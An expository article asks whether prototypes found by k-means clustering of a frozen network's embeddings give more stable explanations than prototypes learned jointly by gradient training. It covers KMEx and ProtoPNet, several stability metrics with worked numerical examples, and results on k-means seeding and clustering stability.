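# Are Prototypes Found by Clustering More Stable Explanations than Prototypes Learned by Gradient Training?

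## Prototype explanations and two ways of making prototypes

A prototype-based model is a classifier that compares its input with a small set of stored reference points, called prototypes, and bases its prediction on how similar they are. Each prototype represents a typical example of a class or a typical part of one. The comparison also serves as the explanation. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the model predicts the species and shows the stored examples that the photograph most resembles. Such models are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. They are used for tasks ranging from identifying birds to reading chest X-rays.

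Prototype explanations are older than deep learning. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, picked a few representative training examples from each class as a summary for specialists, and assigned each new case the class of its nearest representative. From a set of handwritten digits, their method chose sevens with and without a serif, and left out any that looked too much like a one.

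Two photographs of the same bird can differ in nearly every pixel, so current models compare images using features computed by a neural network. The part of the network called the encoder turns each input into a vector of features, called an embedding. A prototype is a vector in the same space. The model computes a similarity score from the distance between the embedding and the prototype, and the score rises as the two get closer. Since people can't readily interpret a list of several hundred numbers, the user sees the training image, or the piece of one, whose embedding is nearest to the prototype.

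Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) worked through one such decision in *This Looks Like That*, using their network ProtoPNet, which many later models extend. The input was a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species corresponds to a woodpecker's head in a training photograph, and it matched the new bird's head with a similarity of 6.499. Another corresponds to a wing and matched the new bird's wing with a similarity of 4.392. ProtoPNet computes a weighted sum of such scores for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. The user sees the new photograph with boxes around the head and wing, each beside the training patch it resembles.

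The head and the wing are part prototypes, which means the model compares each with the embedding of one region of the image. The model compares a whole-image prototype with a single embedding of the entire image, which in a standard convolutional network is the average of the region embeddings. Explanations from whole-image prototypes are coarser because they show that one bird looks like another but not which part mattered.

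In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that a comparison with reference vectors is no easier to interpret than a linear classifier unless the prototypes are constrained, tied to real data and validated. A model's interpretability therefore depends a lot on where its prototypes come from.

### Clustering the embeddings of a finished network

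One way to make prototypes is to train the network as usual and look for them afterwards. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) present a short procedure for this, the K-Means Explainer (KMEx). They wanted to avoid the special architectures and loss functions that prototype models usually need, since trained ordinary classifiers already exist in large numbers.

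The recipe starts from such a classifier, which consists of an encoder and a final linear layer that converts the embedding into one score per class. It is trained without prototypes. In the main experiments the encoder is a ResNet34, a common convolutional network, and the embedding has 512 dimensions. The next step is to freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and pass every training image of one class through it. This gives one point per image. The clustering algorithm k-means then divides the points into k groups, and the centres of these groups are the prototypes of the class. The procedure is repeated separately for every other class.

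What k-means tries to minimise is the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups. With embeddings z, groups S₁ to Sₖ and centres c₁ to cₖ, the objective is

$$\min_{S_1,\dots,S_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{z\in S_j}\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2,\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{z\in S_j}z .$$

The usual procedure for k-means clustering is Lloyd's algorithm. *On the Efficiency of K-Means Clustering* (2020) gives the standard steps. The algorithm starts with k data points as provisional centres, drawn at random or, in the k-means++ variant, chosen to lie far apart. It then alternates between an assignment step, which puts each point in the group of its nearest centre, and a refinement step, which moves each centre to the mean of its group.

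Suppose the embeddings are the single numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the provisional centres are 1 and 2. The first assignment leaves 1 alone and groups 2, 9 and 10 together, so the centres move to 1 and 7. Since 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7, it changes groups, and the centres move to 1.5 and 9.5. After that nothing changes and the algorithm stops. Neither step can increase the total, so the algorithm always stops eventually, but it doesn't always find the best possible grouping, and different starting centres can lead to different prototypes.

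The last step of the recipe discards the linear layer. To classify a new image, the converted model computes its embedding, finds the nearest prototype from any class, and outputs that prototype's class. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) observe in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that the linear layer contains one vector per class that could be treated as a prototype, because the layer scores an image by the dot product of its embedding with that vector. But ordinary training only has to make these vectors separate the classes, so they can lie far from any actual embedding and represent the data badly. A k-means centre, by contrast, is the mean of the embeddings in its cluster.

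A centre is an average, however, and usually matches no training image exactly, so the user sees the nearest training image instead. Gautam and colleagues defend this approximation by arguing that k-means is unlikely to place a centre far from the data. They also add a heat map of the pixels in the new image that contributed to the match. For one photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the head, beak and eyes, along with a patch of sky.

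KMEx in this form uses whole-image prototypes, five per class on most of the data sets that Gautam and colleagues tried. The same method works on parts of images. In a preliminary version, they clustered the 49 region embeddings of each bird photograph instead of averaging them, then assigned each region a species and classified the photograph by majority vote.

### Learning prototypes together with the encoder

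ProtoPNet treats the prototypes as parameters of the network, on the same footing as the encoder's weights, and gradient descent adjusts both. The encoder of Chen and colleagues takes its convolutional layers from a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adds two more. It turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 embeddings, each for one region. Every species has ten part prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in their data. For a prototype p and an image x, the similarity score is

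$$g_p(x)=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon},$$

where z runs over the 49 region embeddings and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A region far from the prototype scores close to 0. Only the best-matching region counts, so a prototype for a head can find the head wherever it appears in the picture.

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent changes the encoder and the prototypes at the same time, to minimise a sum of three losses:

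$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the ordinary penalty for misclassifying a training image. The other two shape the embedding space, with λ₁ and λ₂ as their weights:

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert^2 .$$

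Here z runs over the regions of training image i, and the set with subscript yᵢ holds the prototypes of that image's true class. The cluster loss falls when each image has at least one region close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss falls when an image's regions are far from the prototypes of other classes, which discourages prototypes for features that many species share, such as plain grey feathers. During the first pass through this stage, the final linear layer is fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class.

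The cluster loss closely resembles the k-means objective, since both add up squared distances to the nearest centre. But k-means moves only the centres, because the encoder is frozen. In ProtoPNet, the gradient step that moves the prototypes also changes the encoder, which moves the points. The cluster loss can also be low when only one region per image is close to a prototype, whereas the k-means objective includes the distance for every point.

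In the second stage, projection, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest region embedding from the training images of its class. Each prototype is then the embedding of a real image patch, so the picture shown beside the bird is the exact patch that the prototype encodes. Moving the prototypes could change the predictions, but they prove that, under certain conditions, a correctly classified image keeps its prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin.

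The third stage trains only the final linear layer and keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed. An added penalty pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero. Without it, the model could, for example, classify a bird as a woodpecker because it has no sparrow features, which is a poor explanation. The three stages can be repeated in a cycle.

A comparison between the two routes thus varies both the method of finding prototypes and the encoder. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of gastrointestinal images, avoids a numerical comparison with jointly trained networks because the quality of their prototypes and the adaptation of their encoder "cannot be disentangled". However, gradient training does not by itself imply joint training, since *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to learn prototypes on a frozen encoder.

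### How far "post-hoc" fits the clustering route

A post-hoc method explains a trained network without changing its predictions. Heat maps of important pixels are a common example. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with such methods. They note that one could find the patches that most excite one of a trained network's filters and call them prototypes, but the network does not use them in its computation, so the explanation may not match the decision.

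That objection does not apply to KMEx, because its nearest-centre classifier is a new model that makes its own predictions from the prototypes and can disagree with the original network on some images. Gautam and colleagues accordingly write that the conversion is "not a post-hoc explainability method per se". The prototypes are still made after training, so the word post-hoc is accurate in that respect. Boubekki and Clemmensen use the term "post-hoc self-explanation", which covers both the timing and the new model's use of its own prototypes. The user receives an explanation of the converted model, which applies to the original network only in so far as the two share an encoder.

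### Why it matters whether explanations stay the same

Suppose we retrain the woodpecker model with a different random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. It still predicts "red-bellied woodpecker", but the explanation now highlights the tail and some bark. Each explanation may accurately describe the model that produced it. But a user who accepted the first prediction because the head and wing looked right has lost that reason, and has no better one for trusting the second. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if faint noise in the photograph moves the box from the head to the foot without changing the predicted species.

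Both cases are plausible. In the experiments of *Agree to Disagree* (2021), networks with identical architectures learned different features when only the seed, the order of the training data or a similar setting changed. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), changing the model's seed altered the explanations far more than changing the explanation method's seed. Neither work concerns prototypes, but *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) holds that prototype models should give identical explanations for identical inputs, and notes that initialisation and seeds can prevent this.

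Janusz and colleagues describe how a slight change to an image can activate a different set of prototypes. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) shows a prototype matching one body part in a photograph and another after a small disturbance to the image. It also shows a prototype matching different parts in two undisturbed photographs. This is a more basic problem for the explanation, because a user who has learned to read the prototype as "wing" will misread it when it matches a different part of the next bird.

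Gautam and colleagues raised the question of whether clustering helps when they found that KMEx alone did not produce more robust explanations. They had expected this, because other prototype models enforce robust or stable prototypes during training and the KMEx conversion does not.

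## What counts as a stable explanation and how it is measured

Four changes can test whether an explanation is stable: adding noise to the woodpecker photograph, running k-means again, running k-means on a different sample of training images, and retraining the whole network. An explanation can be stable under one of these changes but not another, so each change tests a separate kind of stability.

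| Kind | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation stability | The input, slightly | The encoder and the prototypes |
| Refit stability | The random start of the prototype step | The encoder and the data |
| Resampling stability | The data in the prototype step | The encoder |
| Retraining stability | The random seed of the whole model, and with it the encoder and the prototypes | The training data, the architecture and the settings |

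### How a test can favour one route

For perturbation stability, *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* adds the condition that the explanation should stay the same provided that the model's classification does. If the noise changes the classification from woodpecker to sparrow, the explanation ought to change too.

Joint training may have an advantage here because its loss function can include the disturbance. PIP-Net, a part-prototype model, learns to give the same prototype scores to two altered versions of a photograph, so a test with similar alterations repeats its training task. KMEx does not change the encoder, so its embeddings react to noise exactly as they did in the original classifier. But whole-image prototypes can also look stable because they are coarse. If the explanation is the nearest of five prototypes, it changes only when noise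 pushes the embedding across the border between two clusters. In ProtoPNet, each of a species' ten prototypes has its own box, and any of these boxes can move.

Refit stability suits clustering better than joint training, because a jointly trained model has no separate prototype step to repeat. For k-means, the test measures how much the prototypes depend on the starting centres. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) describes how the algorithm can jump between local minima, which are groupings that no single step can improve. With a fixed seed, k-means returns identical prototypes every time, but this only shows that the computer repeated the same calculation. Comparing the refit stability of k-means with the retraining stability of ProtoPNet would also be unfair, because only ProtoPNet's encoder would change between runs. A fairer comparison would fit both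 kinds of prototypes on the same frozen encoder, which is possible with a method like ProtoQuant.

Resampling stability has a standard definition in the theory of clustering. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, defines the instability of an algorithm as the expected distance between the clusterings it produces from two samples of the same size:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(k,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(C_k(S),\,C_k(S')\big)\big].$$

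Here S and S′ are independent samples of n points, Cₖ is the resulting division into k clusters, and d is a distance between two such divisions. Researchers usually have only one data set, so they draw random subsamples from it or add noise to its points, cluster each version, and average the distances between the clusterings. Two clusterings may cover different points, but k-means clusterings can be extended to the same points by assigning each point to the cluster with the nearest centre.

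Measured stability depends heavily on how much the data are changed. A subsample that leaves out very little produces nearly the same clusters whatever the data look like, which von Luxburg calls trivial stability, while a very small subsample may destroy the structure. Each new run can also reach a different local minimum, so the result can include refit instability. To separate the two effects, von Luxburg analyses both the real k-means algorithm and an idealised version that always finds the best grouping.

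This test also favours clustering if the encoder stays frozen. The encoder has normally been trained on the full training set, so its embeddings already reflect the images that a subsample omits. A jointly trained model has to learn both its encoder and its prototypes from the subsample.

Retraining stability is the fairest test, provided that both methods retrain from scratch. A clustering method that uses a downloaded encoder has nothing to retrain, so its result measures only refit stability. What a new seed changes also varies between studies. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares three studies of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe another network's activations as combinations of a few learned vectors. Two of the studies changed the initial weights between runs and kept the order of the training data. The third changed the order but started the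 learned vectors from the same k-means centres, so these were identical across runs before training began.

### Consistency and stability scores for part prototypes

Huang and colleagues designed two scores based on the positions of object parts, which people marked in the photographs. Their main data set is CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with 15 categories of parts, such as back, breast, eye and leg. For each prototype and photograph, they find the point of highest similarity and centre a box of 72 × 72 pixels on it. They then record which parts lie inside the box as a vector o of 15 entries, with a 1 for each part inside and a 0 for each part outside.

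The consistency score measures whether a prototype falls on the same part in different birds. If Iⱼ is the set of test images from the class of prototype j, and M is the number of prototypes, then

$$a_j=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}o_j(x),\qquad S_{\mathrm{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_{j,i}\ge\mu\}.$$

Each entry of aⱼ is the share of images in which the box contains a particular part. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set the threshold μ to 0.8, so a prototype is consistent if the same part lies inside its box in at least 80% of the images.

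The stability score repeats the procedure after adding noise ξ to each image:

$$S_{\mathrm{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb{1}\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\}.$$

The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. A second version uses adversarial noise, computed to disturb the prototype's similarity map as much as possible. Huang and colleagues found that its results were consistent with those from Gaussian noise.

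Suppose a model has two prototypes, A and B, and there are five test photographs with three annotated parts: beak, wing and foot. A's box contains the beak in four photographs and the wing in the fifth. Its averages are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so A is consistent. B's box contains the beak twice, the wing twice and the foot once. Its highest average is 0.4, so B is not consistent. One of the two prototypes is consistent, so the model's consistency score is 50%. After noise is added, A's box contains the same parts as before in three of the five photographs, and B's box does in all five. The model's stability score is the average of 0.6 and 1, which is 80%. B gets the highest possible stability score even though it matches a beak in one bird and a foot in another.

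The stability score requires the two lists to be identical. A box counts as changed if it moves a few pixels and loses the eye but keeps the beak, and as unchanged if it moves farther but still contains the same annotated parts.

Both scores remain in use, but they need part annotations, which few data sets have. *OPAL* (2026) reports them only on the CUB birds. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, a data set with annotations for beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. Other measures don't need annotations. Janusz and colleagues record how far a perturbation changes a prototype's similarity score, its rank among the prototypes and its location, and they also record the model's accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) combines the consistency score with tests that disturb the whole image.

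The standard form of KMEx uses whole-image prototypes, which have no best-matching region, so the box procedure does not apply to it. The two scores also do not measure retraining stability. Huang and colleagues average their own model's results over four seeds, but two runs can have the same score with entirely different prototypes.

### Matching the prototypes of two runs

To find out whether two runs produced the same prototypes, one has to compare the prototypes themselves. Their order is arbitrary, because a head prototype can be number 3 in one run and number 8 in the next. The matching distance therefore pairs them up before comparing. In the version that Brzozowski and Chung use, with prototypes p₁ to pₘ from one run and q₁ to qₘ from the other, it is

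$$H=\frac1m\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{p_i\cdot q_{\pi(i)}}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert q_{\pi(i)}\rVert}\right),$$

where π runs over all ways of pairing each p with a different q. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

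Suppose one run produces the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second run produces (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Compared in the order listed, their cosine similarities are 0 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.3, so the runs seem to disagree. The best pairing matches (1, 0) with (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) with its exact copy. This gives similarities of 0.8 and 1, a mean of 0.9, and a matching distance of 0.1.

A variant that takes less compute compares each prototype with its nearest neighbour in the other run and lets several prototypes share one neighbour. This can hide a missing prototype. If both prototypes of the first run are (0, 1) and the second run has (0, 1) and (1, 0), the variant gives a distance of 0 when it starts from the first run, even though the first run has no prototype corresponding to (1, 0). The matching distance is 0.5. According to earlier work that Brzozowski and Chung cite, the two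 measures usually give similar values for sparse autoencoders because matching pairs most vectors with their nearest neighbour. Either measure can overstate agreement when all embeddings lie far from the origin in a similar direction.

Some studies do not match prototypes between runs. *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) judges stability from scatter plots of prototypes learned from pulse and motion sensor data with ten seeds, and finds nearly identical cluster shapes and arrangements. This is weaker evidence than a low matching distance, because two plots can look alike even if some prototypes have no close counterpart.

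### Comparing models with different encoders

The matching distance is meaningful only if both sets of prototypes lie in the same embedding space. Two separately trained encoders usually give the same image different coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) attributes this to the random initial weights, the order of the data and other random factors in training. It finds that the distances between embeddings stay roughly the same even when the coordinates differ.

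Suppose a second encoder produces the first encoder's embeddings rotated by a quarter turn. The first model has a head prototype at (1, 0) and a wing prototype at (0, 1). In the second model, the head is at (0, 1) and the wing is at (−1, 0). The rotation preserves all distances, so both models make the same predictions and show the same training images. Yet the matching distance is 1, as large as for unrelated vectors at right angles, and the second model's head prototype has the same coordinates as the first model's wing prototype.

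Undoing a rotation would fix this example, but real encoders differ in more complicated ways. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) trained several autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) five times each with different seeds. It compared their embedding spaces while ignoring one type of difference at a time, and no single type accounted for the mismatch. A large matching distance between separately trained models can therefore come from differences in their coordinate systems alone.

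One way around the problem is to compare which inputs share a prototype. Each model assigns every image to its most similar prototype, which divides the images into groups, and the two divisions can be compared without any reference to coordinates. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) credits to Hubert and Arabie. It looks at pairs of images. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, writes it in terms of four counts: A pairs share a group in the first division, B pairs share one in the second, T pairs share one in both, and M is the total number of pairs. Then

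$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T-AB/M}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/M}.$$

AB/M is the number of pairs we would expect two unrelated divisions with the same group sizes to have in common. Identical divisions score 1, chance agreement scores 0, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

For instance, suppose the first model groups six images as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. There are 15 pairs, with A = 6, B = 7 and T = 4. The two models treat 10 pairs alike, since 4 are together in both and 6 are apart in both. The older Rand index is the share of pairs treated alike, which is 0.67 here. On average, 2.8 pairs would be together in both by chance, so the adjusted index is 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32.

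Gates points out that large groups dominate measures based on pairs, so the index can stay high while a small group changes completely. Class labels cause a second problem when each prototype belongs to a single class. Two accurate models will put woodpeckers and sparrows in different groups whatever their prototypes look like, and the correction for chance does not account for this. With ten classes of equal size and five equally used prototypes in each, two models that split every class at random would score about 0.18. Computing the index separately within each class avoids this second problem.

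The other option is to compare the training images the models show. If two runs each illustrate a species with five photographs and have three in common, the overlap is 60%. This measure is close to what the user sees, but it is strict because two nearly identical photographs of one bird count as different. A small movement of a k-means centre can replace one with the other.

### What the Co-12 recipe recommends for repeated runs

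The Co-12 recipe covers repeated runs under a property it calls consistency, which is unrelated to the consistency score of Huang and colleagues. It suggests comparing the explanations of models trained with different initial weights or a different order of training data. Other sources of randomness to watch for include data augmentation (random changes to the training images), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), batch normalisation, software and hardware.

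Reporting accuracy over several runs is not enough to show that explanations are stable. The recipe cites work on ordinary neural networks in which randomness hardly changed overall accuracy but had a much larger effect on results for certain parts of the data. It proposes measuring how much randomness changes the decisions and explanations of prototype models, and comparing the results with those of standard classifiers.

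"The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers" found few tests in the literature of whether explanations stay the same between training runs. The evaluation of ProtoPool, a model whose classes share prototypes, reported negligible differences between runs in how the classes shared them. But the prototypes could change between runs even if the pattern of sharing stayed the same.

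Careful programming can remove most of the randomness, but the code runs more slowly, and the recipe's advice is to weigh that slowdown against how critical the application is. Removing randomness helps other researchers reproduce an experiment, though running it with one fixed seed doesn't show what explanations another seed would have given.

### The relevance-ordering curve

Gautam and colleagues reported that KMEx alone did not produce more robust explanations, measuring robustness with a relevance-ordering curve. They ranked each image's pixels by relevance, using the heat map for the prototype most similar to the image. They then replaced the pixels with white noise, starting with the least relevant, and tracked the model's probability for its original prediction. The area under the curve is large if this probability stays high until only the most relevant pixels remain.

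Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, ran a version of the test in reverse. They started with a random image, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and observed how quickly the classifier's score returned to its original value. They wanted to find out whether a heat map identifies the pixels that determine the decision.

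The procedure tests whether an explanation is accurate. It computes one heat map from the undisturbed image and never compares it with a second one. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies on the woodpecker's head, and another produces one that relies on the tail. If each heat map correctly marks the pixels its model uses, both can have a large area even though the explanations disagree completely. A heat map that never changes but marks the wrong pixels would have a small area.

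The area also depends on how well the classifier tolerates noise. A model that remains confident when most of the image is missing can score well even with a poor ranking of the pixels. Gautam and colleagues therefore also plot a curve for each model with the pixels replaced in random order.

### Stable but useless explanations

A prototype that always matches the top-left corner of the photograph, where there is only sky, gets the full stability score because its box contains no bird parts before or after the noise is added. It could also come out the same in every run. It fails the consistency test because no part ever lies inside the box, but a prototype that always falls on the bird's back would pass both tests even if the back were useless for telling the species apart.

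One practical concern is that prototypes may match the background instead of the object. The Co-12 recipe cites a study by Xu-Darme and colleagues of ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. With the original method of drawing the matching region, 35% of the prototypes did not overlap with the bird. A more precise method reduced this to 0.5%, so most of the apparent background matches came from how the regions were drawn.

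Clustering has the same weakness. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) notes that a large enough sample from a distribution with no separate groups may still give a very stable clustering. von Luxburg describes data with three clusters, two of which lie close together. Given a reasonable amount of data, idealised k-means set to find two clusters merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the three clusters were equally far apart, which two it merged would vary from sample to sample. If each cluster were a kind of bird, a user in the first case would see the same two prototypes after every resampling, with no sign that one of them represented two kinds.

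## The case that clustering gives more stable prototypes

Boubekki and Clemmensen argue for computing prototypes after training. They write that learning them jointly takes a complicated alternating procedure and can lower accuracy. Although their argument isn't about stability, it suggests that clustering could be more stable because it is simpler, which leaves less to change from run to run.

The argument applies to refit and resampling stability. It does not cover perturbation stability, because clustering does not change how a frozen encoder responds to noise. It also does not cover retraining stability, because a new encoder gives k-means a new set of points.

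### A frozen encoder and a single objective

k-means looks for centres among points that stay still. If two runs on the same embeddings disagree, the cause can only be the starting centres. Both sets of prototypes also lie in the same space, so the matching distance applies directly. In ProtoPNet the embeddings move too, so a small early difference between two runs changes the next step for the prototypes, and the runs can drift apart.

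k-means also minimises one quantity, whereas ProtoPNet balances three losses whose weights someone has to choose. Other jointly trained models are no simpler. Gautam and colleagues describe FLINT, which learns a dictionary of attributes alongside its classifier. Its developers found that using all the losses from the start could lead to poor solutions, so they switch between combinations of losses on a fixed schedule. Each weight and each switch is another setting that can affect the prototypes. With k-means, the main choices are the number of clusters and the starting centres.

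A single objective on fixed points also makes it easy to choose between runs, since the grouping with the smaller total squared distance is better by that objective. Repeated runs take little compute because the encoder processes the training images only once. Ten refits require only ten short clusterings, while ten versions of ProtoPNet require ten training runs. Boubekki and Clemmensen name scaling to very large data sets as the main limitation of their method, although their preliminary results suggest that performance holds up when k-means is fitted to only a subset of the data.

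### Averaging over many embeddings

Suppose a cluster has 500 embeddings with their mean at zero, and one outlier joins it at distance 10. The new centre lies at

$$\frac{500\cdot 0+10}{501}\approx 0.02 .$$

Adding an outlier at distance d from the centre of n points moves the centre by d/(n + 1). Averaging also limits the effect of resampling. The mean of n randomly drawn embeddings typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so using four times as many images halves the error. By contrast, a projected ProtoPNet prototype equals the embedding of a single image patch. If a new sample leaves out the image containing that patch, the prototype has to move to a different patch.

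The stability of a cluster's centre depends heavily on the cluster's size. The CUB bird data have about 30 training photographs per species. With five whole-image prototypes per species, each centre is the mean of about six embeddings, and the same outlier moves it by 10/7, or about 1.4. Clustering the 49 region embeddings of each photograph gives nearly 300 points per prototype, but these come from the same 30 photographs, so they carry less independent information than 300 separate images would.

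The calculation also assumes that the outlier stays in the cluster. k-means minimises the total squared distance between points and their prototypes, and keeping the outlier adds almost 100 to that total. If merging two other clusters would add less, the best solution merges them and gives the outlier its own prototype. One mislabelled photograph could then change the whole set of prototypes.

A stable centre does not guarantee a stable explanation, because the image shown to the user can change even when the centre hardly moves. Suppose two training images lie on opposite sides of the centre, at distances 1.00 and 1.01, and the user sees the closer one. If the centre moves 0.02 towards the other image, the distances become 1.02 and 0.99, and the user sees that image instead. The two images may look quite different, because their embeddings are about 2 apart. Showing several nearby images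 for each prototype would make a complete change less likely.

### Poor starting centres, seeding and restarts

The argument so far relies on k-means finding the same grouping each time, but the grouping can change with the starting centres. For example, the best way to split the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1) into two clusters is to separate the left pair from the right pair, which gives a total squared distance of 1. If the centres start at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), k-means instead groups the two lower points together and the two upper points together. Each centre is already the mean of its pair, so the algorithm stops there, with a total squared distance of 9.

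Moving (3, 0) to the upper pair and updating the centres would lower the k-means objective to 6.67. Lloyd's algorithm never makes this move, because (3, 0) is closer to its current centre. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which k-means stops at a solution that is not even locally optimal.

The bad split can still occur when the algorithm starts from actual data points. If it draws two of the four points at random, two of the six possible draws, the left pair and the right pair, lead to the bad split. The k-means++ method lowers this risk by drawing the first centre uniformly and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If the first centre is (0, 0), the squared distances to the other points are 1, 9 and 10, so k-means++ picks the other point in the same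 pair with probability 1/20, and the chance of failure falls from 33% to 5%. If the gap between the pairs widens from 3 to 10, ordinary random starts still fail a third of the time, while k-means++ fails in only about 0.5% of runs.

Restarts reduce the risk further. In the original example, the best of three k-means++ runs misses the best split once in 8,000 attempts. Real data can be harder. *The k-means-u\* algorithm* (2017) reports a test problem on which k-means++ found the optimum in 48–50% of runs. Two runs on such data would often disagree, but the best of ten runs would miss the optimum about once in 700 attempts.

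No general guarantee is that strong, because finding the best grouping is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently for all data. In *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++*, Reddy (2026) determined how bad the seeding can be on average for the worst possible data. The expected sum of squared distances from points to their nearest centres is at most 5 times the optimum for two clusters and about 6.70 times for five, and no smaller factors would hold for all data. In one family of worst cases, the data contain a tight group with a single outlier. The seeding is more likely to choose distant points, so it occasionally picks the outlier and leaves the group without a nearby centre.

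For five clusters, this means that the best of ten runs has an objective value at most 13.4 times the optimum, with a probability above 99.9%. This bound is too weak to rule out bad prototypes, since the bad split in the four-point example had an objective value only 9 times the optimum.

The benefit of further restarts also shrinks. In *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, de Amorim (2026) proves that the r-th run beats all earlier ones with probability at most 1/r, because the runs are interchangeable and each is equally likely to be the best. The hundredth run has at most a 1% chance of improving on the first 99. Most studies choose the number of restarts arbitrarily. De Amorim instead proposes stopping when the estimated chance of improvement falls below a chosen tolerance.

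de Amorim also cites a benchmark by Fränti and Sieranoja, in which repeating ordinary k-means 100 times reduced the share of wrong clusters from about 15% to 6%. The remaining errors depended on the data. A few restarts were enough when clusters overlapped heavily, but even many could fail when the clusters lay far apart. An explanation by von Luxburg fits this result: once every well-separated cluster has a starting centre, the centres tend to stay where they started. If one cluster begins with two centres and another shares one with its neighbour, later steps may not correct the mistake.

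According to *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025), deterministic seeding methods exist, but they require heavy computation and k-means++ often performs as well. Deterministic seeding would give perfect refit stability by construction, much like a fixed random seed, but the grouping could still be poor.

### Ties and the choice of k

Restarting a clustering algorithm cannot settle a tie between equally good solutions. For example, the four corners of a unit square can be split into left and right pairs or into top and bottom pairs, and both splits have a total squared distance to the cluster means of 1. A solver that always finds an optimum can return either one. No two points are in the same cluster under both splits, so their adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

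*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that such ties determine whether a clustering algorithm that always minimises its objective on the sample is stable as the sample grows. If one grouping is best for the underlying distribution, and every grouping with nearly the same objective value is close to it, then two large samples almost certainly both give groupings close to the best one. These groupings are therefore close to each other, and the expected distance between them falls to zero as the samples grow.

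Ben-David and colleagues also proved that clustering remains unstable, however large the sample, if the distribution has a symmetry, such as a reflection, that turns each of its finitely many best groupings into a different one. Any sample is then as likely as its mirror image, and the two lead to different groupings. They conjectured that having several best groupings always causes instability, even without symmetry, but did not prove it.

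Exact symmetry is rare in real data, so this theory favours clustering when the sample is large enough. It also explains why a stable clustering can have the wrong number of clusters, since stability depends only on whether the best solution is unique. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have no clusters. For every k, the unique best solution cuts the line into k equal pieces, so idealised k-means is stable whatever k is.

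Another of their examples has points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With three clusters, the centres 2, 13 and 15 are as good as 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. If the right-hand interval contains slightly more of the data, splitting it becomes the single best choice, and the result is stable even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

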